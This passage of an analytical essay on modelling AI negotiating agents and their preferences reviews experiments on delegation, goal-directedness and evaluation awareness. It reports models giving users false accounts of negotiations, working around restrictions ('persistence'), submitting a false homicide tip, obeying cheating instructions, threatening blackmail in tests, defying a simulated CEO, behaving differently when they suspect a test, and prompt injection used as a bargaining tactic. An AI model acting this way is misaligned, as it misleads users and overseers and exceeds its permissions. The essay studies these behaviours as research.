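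The separate-agent view predicts that the model will matter, but these figures are better evidence about skill than about preferences. If a program has its own aims, making it more capable can hurt its user, as with the self-driving car that prefers the autobahn. Here the stronger model helped the people it represented, as one would expect if both models were broadly trying to do what their users asked and Opus was better at it. The two models might still differ in their aims, but the prices don't show such a difference.

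How people told their programs to bargain seemed to matter much less. Some asked for a friendly approach and others for very low opening offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found a difference of only about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

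This is weaker evidence against the instrument view than it may seem. The asking prices were instructions too, and they did affect what the sellers received. Only the style of bargaining made no clear difference. Anthropic also had Claude sort the participants by whether they had asked for aggression, which loses most of the differences between their instructions. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero or an effect twice as large.

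The participants hardly noticed which model they had. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance. They also rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. This is a problem for formal models that treat the program as the user's strategy, such as the meta-game between users, because they assume that users know roughly what results each program will bring when they choose one.

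### Why the two markets disagree

Anthropic notes the tension with the used-car experiment. One likely reason is that participants in the used-car experiment had more control. The car sellers and buyers wrote whole playbooks and could test them repeatedly, while Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes and the company built each program's instructions from their answers. Claude's interview may have removed some of the differences in how people express themselves.

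The two studies also compared models in different ways. Anthropic put a strong model and a weak one into the same market, where one could profit from the other's weakness. Stanford HAI describes research that likewise found large differences in negotiating skill when models bargained with each other. So the 63% from the car sale and the few dollars from Anthropic's market measure different things. The model has more room to matter when everyone writes excellent instructions, as do the instructions when the models are equally good.

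A larger competition suggests that the user's influence and the model's can't be fully separated. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025), participants repeatedly revised instructions for negotiating programs, which then took part in more than 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, one highly effective tactic was prompt injection, slipping text into a message so that the other program treats it as a command. The user thinks of the tactic, but it works only because of how the opposing model processes text. The same instruction might achieve nothing against a person or a model trained to ignore such commands.

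### The same people and the same model in three arrangements

Experimenters can also keep the people and the model the same and change how they work together. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) did this with 243 participants in groups of three, who traded coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

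Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help. An adviser suggested a move the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move without consulting the player. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players decided on each turn whether to use the help. The researchers measured a group's gain as a share of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 on this scale.

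| Help available | Change in group gain | Would choose it again | Value of accepted trades proposed with AI | Value of accepted trades proposed without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% | 3.29 | 3.11 |

Players liked the adviser best, but only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's gain. That result is tentative, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after a correction for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

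Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter", in which players who could change or ignore the model's suggestions moved back towards the cautious swaps that people usually make. The table only partly supports this explanation. Accepted trades proposed with the adviser's help were almost as valuable as the delegate's, and there were nearly as many of them (158 and 160). The larger difference was in the trades that people proposed without AI.

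The researchers think the delegates' good offers improved the trading for everyone. Another possibility is that players with a delegate took the turn themselves when they could already see a good trade. Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 of them to answer. This left players less time to weigh its advice but did not affect delegates.

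If the effect is real, it favours treating the person and the model as a combined system, because neither the people nor the model changed. It gives less support to the idea that they are partners in a joint action. A player who revises a plan with a coach comes much closer to Bratman's conditions for acting together than one who hands over the turn, yet coaching brought no clear gain. A defender of the instrument view could argue that the adviser, the coach and the delegate are three tools built on the same model. The experiment can't rule this out, since it measured only how much value people gained.

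Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and language models play a version of the same game separately. GPT-4o gained about as much as the people did, but the models bargained very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the models often gave away more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. The models had the same assigned goal as the people and no user to instruct them, so this style of bargaining came from the models themselves. Whether such a style amounts to a preference is a question for tests of models without users.

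### A user who stays in the conversation

In both the used-car experiment and Anthropic's market, users had no further say once the real bargaining began. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the user stays involved. In 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games with eight models, some programs worked from a written description of the user's preferences. Others had to ask the user about them and get the user's approval for the final deal. The user was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

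| User's involvement | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Present but gives no guidance | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Gives guidance throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The last two columns show the share of negotiations in which the program misbehaved at least once. Most misconduct towards users consisted of false or incomplete reports, such as telling a user that the seller had refused to lower the price when the seller had never said so.

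Payouts depended on what the user contributed, as the instrument view predicts. A user who replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing by being present. The misconduct is harder to attribute to the user, because it appeared even when the user asked for nothing. It also varied between models. With a fully involved user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards the user in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Predicting the misconduct would require knowing both the model and whether a user was present, so of these results it comes closest to the pure pairing pattern.

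Pan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the programs' misconduct and payouts, so they describe the misconduct as a failure rather than a bargaining tactic. It therefore doesn't show that the programs were pursuing aims of their own. A program might have wanted something other than money, such as the user's approval, but the experiment didn't test for that.

Real users may also behave differently from simulated ones. GPT-5.6 Terra has extensive knowledge of negotiation, so part of the 13.7% could come from one model advising another. A person who knows less about it might add less.

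### Asking a program to cheat

Delegation can also affect what users are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls. Over ten rolls, an honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

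Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

| How participants reported their rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Personally | 95% |
| By stating what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

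Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to tell the machine to lie. Someone who sets the dial to profit can leave the method to the program. The programs had no stake in the result, so the change in cheating came from the users, which fits the instrument view. But the users' payoffs must then include more than money, because a model with only monetary payoffs would predict that everybody cheats, however they give their instructions.

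The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The other 85% may not all have intended to cheat. The overall pattern still held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they analysed the reported rolls instead of the categories.

In another part of the study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more of it from machines. When the instructions called for cheating on every roll, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same by default.

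The human agents behaved like separate agents whose scruples could override an instruction, while the models behaved much more like tools. Their obedience doesn't prove that they had no preferences, since an obedient employee has preferences too. These models are also several generations old. The researchers were able to reduce the cheating by adding a strongly worded ban specific to the task, so how far a model obeys its user depends partly on who else can write its instructions.

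### Delegation in groups that share a risk

Experiments with human delegates had already suggested that people use delegation to get selfish results with less damage to their reputation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people had to choose someone to decide on a donation for them, and tended to choose those who would give least. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that delegating selfish decisions shifts blame away from the person who delegates, and that a machine can be even more useful than a human for avoiding punishment.

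People don't always treat others worse for delegating, though. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated another player about equally well whether that player had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had been assigned at random to decide.

Delegation can make people more cooperative in groups that share a risk. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a member could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each person had a 90% chance of losing it. Each member keeps 20 units if everyone gives 20, and an average of 4 if nobody gives anything, but any one member would rather let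 the others pay.

Some participants chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and others set a program's rules themselves. For instance, a program could give 4 when the others had given little and nothing when they had given a lot. More of the groups that used programs reached the target than groups that played directly. The samples were small: 15 groups chose programs, 8 customised them and 12 played directly. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and programs, and people tended to assume that the programs gave less than humans did.

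A later experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, with 460 people in groups of four, complicates the result. The target was 80, and missing it brought only a 50% chance of loss, so giving 20 each and giving nothing both left people with 20 on average. When players could give 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups that delegated contributed more than groups that played directly. The delegating groups averaged 92 at first, and just under 80 when they unexpectedly got to reprogram and play again. When players could also give 1 or 3, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, and significantly fewer of the delegating groups did. In every version, people who delegated gave something in more rounds, but contributions within their groups were less equal.

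The programs in these experiments only followed the rules that people chose or wrote, so the results can be explained without attributing preferences to the programs. Delegating changed what the users could do. People who play for themselves can stop giving as soon as someone else does, while people who delegate must settle on a plan before they see how the others behave. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the program therefore works as a commitment. If so, letting users change their programs after every round should remove much of the difference.

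The form of the instructions may partly explain why delegation encouraged cooperation here and cheating in the die-roll study. Users who customised a program had to state exactly how much it would give in each situation, so they could not be vague about how selfish it would be. That can't be the whole explanation, because even people who had to spell out every false report cheated more through a program than in person. The die-roll study also had no group whose members would all lose money if too many of them were selfish.

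## Whether AI models have stable goals of their own

When researchers had language models trade coloured chips without instructions from users, the models often gave away more chips than they asked for. A modeller could treat this habit as a preference for closing trades and include it in the program's payoffs. That would be reasonable only if the preference also appeared elsewhere, for instance when the same model sold a car. The modeller would also have to decide what has the preference, because "the program" can mean several things.

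### The weights, the conversation or the character

A language model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training and then leave fixed while people use the model. A company can run many copies of the same weights at once, and each running copy, called an instance, has its own instructions and conversation. Developers also train the model to present a character, such as the helpful assistant Claude. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, 2026) describes such a character as something that many instances can share, and the model as a resource that can support many characters.

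| What has the preferences | Where they should stay the same | What could change them |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | In every conversation with the model | Further training |
| One running instance | Within one conversation | New information, or the start of a new conversation |
| The character | Wherever a model presents that character | Instructions to play a different character |

Whether preferences belong to the weights, the instance or the character matters when one model represents both sides of the Camry sale. If they belong to the weights, the seller's and buyer's programs have the same preferences, and any conflict between them comes from their instructions. If each instance has its own, one may want a high price and the other a low one. If they belong to the character, both programs might dislike lying while seeking different prices.

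Researchers disagree about what to count as the agent in an AI system. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, whose work Yoshizawa and Kanai discuss, propose that a model first learns to represent many possible characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think the Assistant, rather than the underlying model, is what might matter morally. Yoshizawa and Kanai think a character isn't enough to identify an agent, because two agents with the same character can build up different memories. They look for a system that treats certain memories, beliefs and goals as its own and uses them to decide what to do. Such a system could keep most of its memories when its developer switched to a new model, though the new model might use them differently.

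They also propose testing whether a commitment belongs to the agent by checking whether the agent keeps it when no current instruction requires it, even when this means giving something up, and revises it when given good reasons. Suppose the seller's program has promised a buyer first refusal. The program would pass the first part of the test if it turned down a better offer to keep that promise after its instructions had stopped mentioning it.

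The boundary drawn around a model can also affect its behaviour. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues compared several possible boundaries and found that changing a model's stated identity shifted its harmful behaviour about as much as changing its goals. One explanation is that a goal like "keep yourself running" depends on what "yourself" refers to. If a company is about to close a conversation and give the work to a fresh copy, a program that takes itself to be the conversation has a reason to interfere, while one that takes itself to be the weights does not. As Yoshizawa and Kanai note, Douglas and colleagues also found that the way people frame a model's identity can influence what the model reports about itself, so asking a model what it is won't determine which boundary is correct.

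### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

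Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1/2, and each has a variance of 1/2. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time and the second over the third 69% of the time. It should also choose the first over the third 93% of the time, and this prediction could turn out to be wrong. With only three outcomes, one could rescue the fit by adjusting the variances. But 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the formula has only 1,000 numbers to adjust.

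Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the utilities predicted choices better in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

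These are mostly stated preferences, and the model doesn't receive the option it picks. To check whether the utilities guide other decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence of a connection, but the utilities don't explain a large minority of the answers.

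A mentalist would be more interested that, in larger models, a simple formula applied to the internal activity could predict choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. The internal activity therefore contains information about the choices, but the model may not use that information to make them.

Developers probably didn't want some of the measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives in each country and found where the two countries' curves were equal. The wording of their question allows another explanation. They described each outcome as an observation and asked about the state of the world it implies, so a model might be judging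 what the news suggests about the world rather than the value of the lives.

If the preferences are real, they weaken the claim that a program's goals always come from somebody's choice. Defenders of the instrument view can still reply that developers can change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

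### What rewording changes

A preference that disappears when a question is rephrased is of little use for prediction. Sclar and colleagues had shown that language models can be sensitive to irrelevant features of a prompt, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. The utilities from these variations correlated strongly with one another in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

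A strong correlation over a wide range of outcomes can hide instability between similar ones. The list of outcomes included both small gifts and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The utilities below are invented.

| Outcome | Utility, first wording | Utility, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| You receive a kayak | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| You receive a parrot | 1.2 | 1.2 |
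| You receive a horse | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The second wording reverses the order of the gifts, yet the correlation between the columns is 0.99. Bargaining depends on close decisions, such as whether to accept $19,000 or wait for another offer. A model could have very stable views on asteroids without having stable views on decisions like these.

When neither outcome was a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tended to answer "B", regardless of which outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%, and the utilities fit much better after this averaging.

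The better fit doesn't show that the models mean to express indifference, because a bias towards "A" could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model favours "A" as if that letter added 2 to an outcome's utility, and the difference between two utilities fluctuates with a variance of 1. If the outcomes are equally good, the model picks "A" 98% of the time in either order. If one is better by 4, the model picks it at least 98% of the time in either order. The bias shows up only in close decisions, and averaging removes it, as the researchers observed. Under both explanations, predicting a single choice between similar options requires knowing which one comes first.

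### Effort towards an assigned goal

A seller might care less about a program's taste in kayaks than about whether it tries to do what she asked. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour gives a low score to an agent that tries hard and fails. Everitt and colleagues correct for this by comparing the agent's performance with what its own abilities allow:

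goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

In one test, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. Picking two blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Suppose a model's accuracy at measuring single blocks implies it could reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves, which is 1.2/1.8 = 2/3.

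All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. No model was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it only slightly more goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait of a model.

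This method assumes that the model knows how to combine the smaller tasks. If it doesn't, a planning failure looks like a lack of effort. The method also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model that aimed for brevity would take fewer measurements. A low score could therefore mean that the model has little drive towards any goal, or that it is pursuing a different one. The models tested are also several generations old.

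*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent by changing its surroundings without changing the difficulty of the task, and also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. The agent coped well with the changed surroundings and with intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals swayed it. A buyer's program could exploit the same weakness in a seller's program.

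### When the model has a view of the test

Models, like people, can behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. In both settings, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

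Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This makes it risky to infer a goal from a failed test. Suppose a tester leaves a note telling the Camry program not to contact buyers directly, and the program ignores it. The program may value a sale more than the restriction, or it may have interpreted the note as a distraction in a test of persistence.

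In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports on Anthropic's audits of its models. A judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

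Users infer goals from even less evidence. In November 2026, several accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, notes that Anthropic had openly limited Claude Fable 5.2's ability in some areas of AI research, and had earlier given Fable 5 hidden safeguards that made it less effective at such work, a decision it later reversed. Poor results in those areas could therefore come from the developer's choices, without the model wanting a project to fail. Breunig adds that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A language model can write a fluent confession whether or not it sabotaged the project.

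*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) describes a small experiment on the question. A coding agent received the same tasks with and without a statement that its code would help train a new model, and sometimes with a further statement that no human would review the work. When the task was to speed up code for graphics chips, the statements raised the cost of a session by 42–62%. Quality fell by 25% at first, but the gap was smaller and inconclusive in a larger rerun. When the task was to repair a training program, the agent took 5.7 turns instead of 4.8, and every run found the same fix. A goal of sabotage should have made the results worse. Extra checking would explain the added turns just as well, and the repair may have been too easy to reveal any difference.

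### Anthropic's unintended actions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during tests and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that included submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on access to data. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

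Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the website contained no description, and submitted the form. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

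There are at least three ways to explain such an action, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If the instructions also prohibit the action | If another model gets the original instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a goal that conflicts with its user's | It looks for another way to reach the goal | The behaviour may disappear |
| The task was poorly specified | The behaviour stops | Other models do much the same |
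| The instructions and the model's habits failed together | The behaviour stops | The behaviour may disappear |

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task when it wrote the false tip to the police, though it says this view may change. A goal of misleading the police doesn't explain the tip well. A program with that goal would have tried to make the tip believable, but Claude left the name and contact fields empty and referred to a description that didn't exist.

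The gap in the instructions explains more, but most people with the same instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a murder. They would have filled the gap themselves, like a mover who walks around a vase that her contract doesn't mention. The joint explanation accounts for both the instructions' reliance on an unwritten rule and the model's failure to apply it. It can also include the test's connection to live websites, without which no tip could have reached the police. But because it includes so much, it is the hardest explanation to refute. Doing so would require rerunning the test with better instructions and the same model, and with the same instructions and a different model.

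In most of the other cases, Claude did meet a restriction. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term for these cases, "persistence", which means that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. According to Anthropic, the models in some earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents also tried only to solve the exercises it had set, and sometimes tried to stop. A mistaken belief that the exercise was a simulation doesn't fully explain what they did. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead.

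A model that persists with a task by breaking a restriction may have taken its goal from its user and still have different preferences. Suppose the user values a finished task at 1 and a broken restriction at −5, while the model acts as if a broken restriction were worth only −0.2. Finishing by a workaround that breaks the restriction is then worth −4 to the user and 0.8 to the model, and stopping is worth 0 to both. Because the user ranks stopping above the workaround and the model does the reverse, their preferences are distinct by the definition used in delegation games, even if the model has no goal once the task is over.

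### Prediction or role-play

Some researchers already describe models as having motives. In case studies of models that act against their users, Anthropic describes a model that "pursues its own motivation", for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Anthropic defends this language on practical grounds, since developers who can point to an agent altering records or hiding a change to its code can then measure similar failures and build safeguards. Dennett would accept such language wherever it improves predictions. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models have genuine value systems and do more than repeat opinions from their training data.

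On the role-play account, a language model produces what a certain character would say or do, and the goals belong to the character, just as Hamlet's goals don't belong to the actor. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Utility Engineering*, which told a model that it was a particular politician and estimated that politician's utilities from its answers to the same questions. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Random answers could not produce a correlation of 0.98, so the model must have answered consistently as both Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. A consistent utility function therefore doesn't prove that the preferences are the model's own.

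The content of models' goals also suggests that the goals come from human writing. Claude once threatened blackmail in test scenarios. Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text about evil AI systems that want to preserve themselves, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says newer models no longer do this. As models from different companies get larger, their utilities become more similar, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is probably because their training data overlap.

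Those who think AI models have goals of their own can reply that the origin of a goal doesn't make it less real, since people also learn what to want from others. Unlike an actor playing a thief, a model playing one can take real money if it has access to a bank account, so the harm is the same whether the goal belongs to the model or to the role it plays.

A test reported by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) illustrates the disagreement. In a fictional scenario, Claude discovered that Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the company's chief executive told Claude to stop raising the alarm, but it carried on and helped an employee blow the whistle. Claude may have valued safety above obedience, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of story and played the honest insider. The researchers built the scenario to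 produce a conflict, so it can't show how often Claude would do this in real work, though the lead researcher argued that it still exposes serious gaps in control.

If a model has fixed goals, they should stay the same when it is given a new name or description of itself, or when it guesses differently about the purpose of a test. If it is playing a role, any of these changes might lead it to play a different one. The evidence is mixed. Measured utilities stay largely the same in other languages and after pages of programming text, but giving a model a new identity changes its harmful behaviour, and stating a different purpose for a safety test changes the results.

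To use the two-player model, game theorists need preferences that stay the same across the negotiations they want to predict, but they don't need to decide what an AI model is really like. An experimenter could have one AI model sell the Camry as several different characters, with the same limits and information each time. If it gave way early as every character, the preference for a quick sale should be attributed to the model's weights. If it did so only as the friendly assistant, the preference should be attributed to that character, and a seller could change the payoffs by writing a different opening line.

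## Whether people's preferences stay fixed when algorithms advise them

The two-player model assumes that both the person and the program have stable goals. An economist who compares the Camry seller's goals with her program's assumes that using the program doesn't change what she wants. That is plausible if the program only carries out instructions. But a program that recommends a price, a video or a medical treatment helps shape the decision, and may change what the person wants from that decision.

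### Advice that is costly to refuse

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a change that happens within a single decision. Take a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient. Treating a healthy patient costs c₁, and leaving an ill one untreated costs c₂. If the probability of illness is p, treating has an expected loss of (1 − p)·c₁ and not treating has one of p·c₂, so the doctor should treat when p is greater than

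c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

The model then adds a cost, Δ, for a mistake made against the algorithm's advice. If the algorithm recommends treatment, the doctor refuses and the patient turns out to be ill, the doctor's loss is c₂ + Δ. The threshold for treating falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

The recommendation can therefore affect the decision in two ways. It may change the doctor's belief p, and it changes the threshold, which depends on what the doctor wants to avoid. In a simpler version of the model, refusing the advice carries a fixed penalty d whether or not the refusal turns out to be wrong, and the threshold is (c₁ − d) / (c₁ + c₂).

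Suppose that any wrong decision costs 1, the doctor thinks illness is 40% likely, and the recommendation adds no information.

| Advice | Expected loss from treating | Expected loss from not treating | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | Don't treat |
| "Treat", and refusing always costs 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | Treat |
| "Treat", and refusing costs 0.3 only if it proves wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 | Don't treat |

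The fixed penalty lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which reverses the doctor's choice even though their beliefs haven't changed. If the penalty applies only to refusals that prove wrong, it has to exceed 0.5 to reverse the choice.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that such costs may have institutional and psychological sources. A doctor who departs from recommended practice may face a malpractice suit if the patient suffers. People also tend to give losses from a reference point more weight than gains, and the recommended action may become that reference point. If losses count double, Δ equals c₂, so not treating has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the doctor treats.

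They also cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice before making their own judgement. The advice may have changed only people's beliefs, not their preferences. They cite a study of bail decisions that is closer to their model, because it found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

### When a recommendation makes decisions worse

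Someone who understands a recommendation and can refuse it without penalty can't do worse on average by receiving it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that they can do worse when refusing carries a penalty. In an invented example, 100 patients look alike to the doctor and 40 of them are ill. Without advice, the doctor treats nobody and makes 40 mistakes. An algorithm then recommends treating 50 of the patients, 22 of whom are ill. Their 44% risk is above the 40% average but still too low to justify treatment. If every refusal carries a penalty equal to 0.3 of a mistake, however, the doctor treats all 50. That leads to 28 unnecessary treatments and 18 untreated illnesses, or 46 mistakes.

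One remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often. If the algorithm recommends treatment only for the ten patients at highest risk, and six of them are ill, the doctor makes four mistakes among those ten and 34 among the rest, or 38 in total. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that moving the algorithm's threshold in this direction is best when the penalty for refusing a recommendation is small and certain technical conditions hold.

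Another option is to let the algorithm answer "don't know", so that the doctor can decide uncertain cases from the examination, without pressure. If this answer adds no penalty of its own, some rule with three answers does at least as well as either the doctor or the algorithm alone. When the algorithm reports a probability, a doctor may read it as a recommendation, so designers can withhold scores near the borderline. This can improve the decisions of a doctor who doesn't feel free to disagree with the algorithm, but for one who does, it only removes information.

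The best advice differs from the best decision even if there is no penalty for rejecting the advice. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a doctor and an algorithm have equally good but separate information. If missing an illness is three times as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily, an algorithm acting alone should treat when its estimate of the risk is above 1/4. An algorithm advising the doctor should recommend treatment only above 1/2, because the doctor will combine the advice with their own information.

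### Software that learns from people who are also learning

A recommender system interacts with the same person repeatedly. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a cycle in which the software chooses what to show, the user clicks or leaves, and the software updates its model of the user. The designer gives the software a fixed goal, such as maximising clicks, so it does best by steering users towards clicking, whether or not that benefits them.

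Users learn too, and they may change in ways nobody planned. A reader who clicks on a partisan article will see more like it, may come to think that most people share its view, and may then click on something more extreme. Burr and colleagues call lasting changes in a user's beliefs or utilities "second-order effects". In 2018, they thought the evidence was not enough to show that such software causes addiction.

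Burr and colleagues also doubt that clicks reveal what people want. They describe a 2012 experiment in which a program learned from headlines and short summaries which stories the BBC's online readers clicked on most. When researchers used it to score 33 news outlets, it ranked tabloids such as the Daily Mirror above the BBC for those same readers. Burr and colleagues suggest that software like this learns what people can't resist. Another possible explanation is that readers enjoy one lurid story among several serious ones but don't want a whole website of them. Either way, an economist who treated the clicks as the readers' preferences would struggle to explain why they visited the BBC.

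### Rewards that a system can influence

In an assistance game, the robot must learn the human's reward function, which its actions cannot change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

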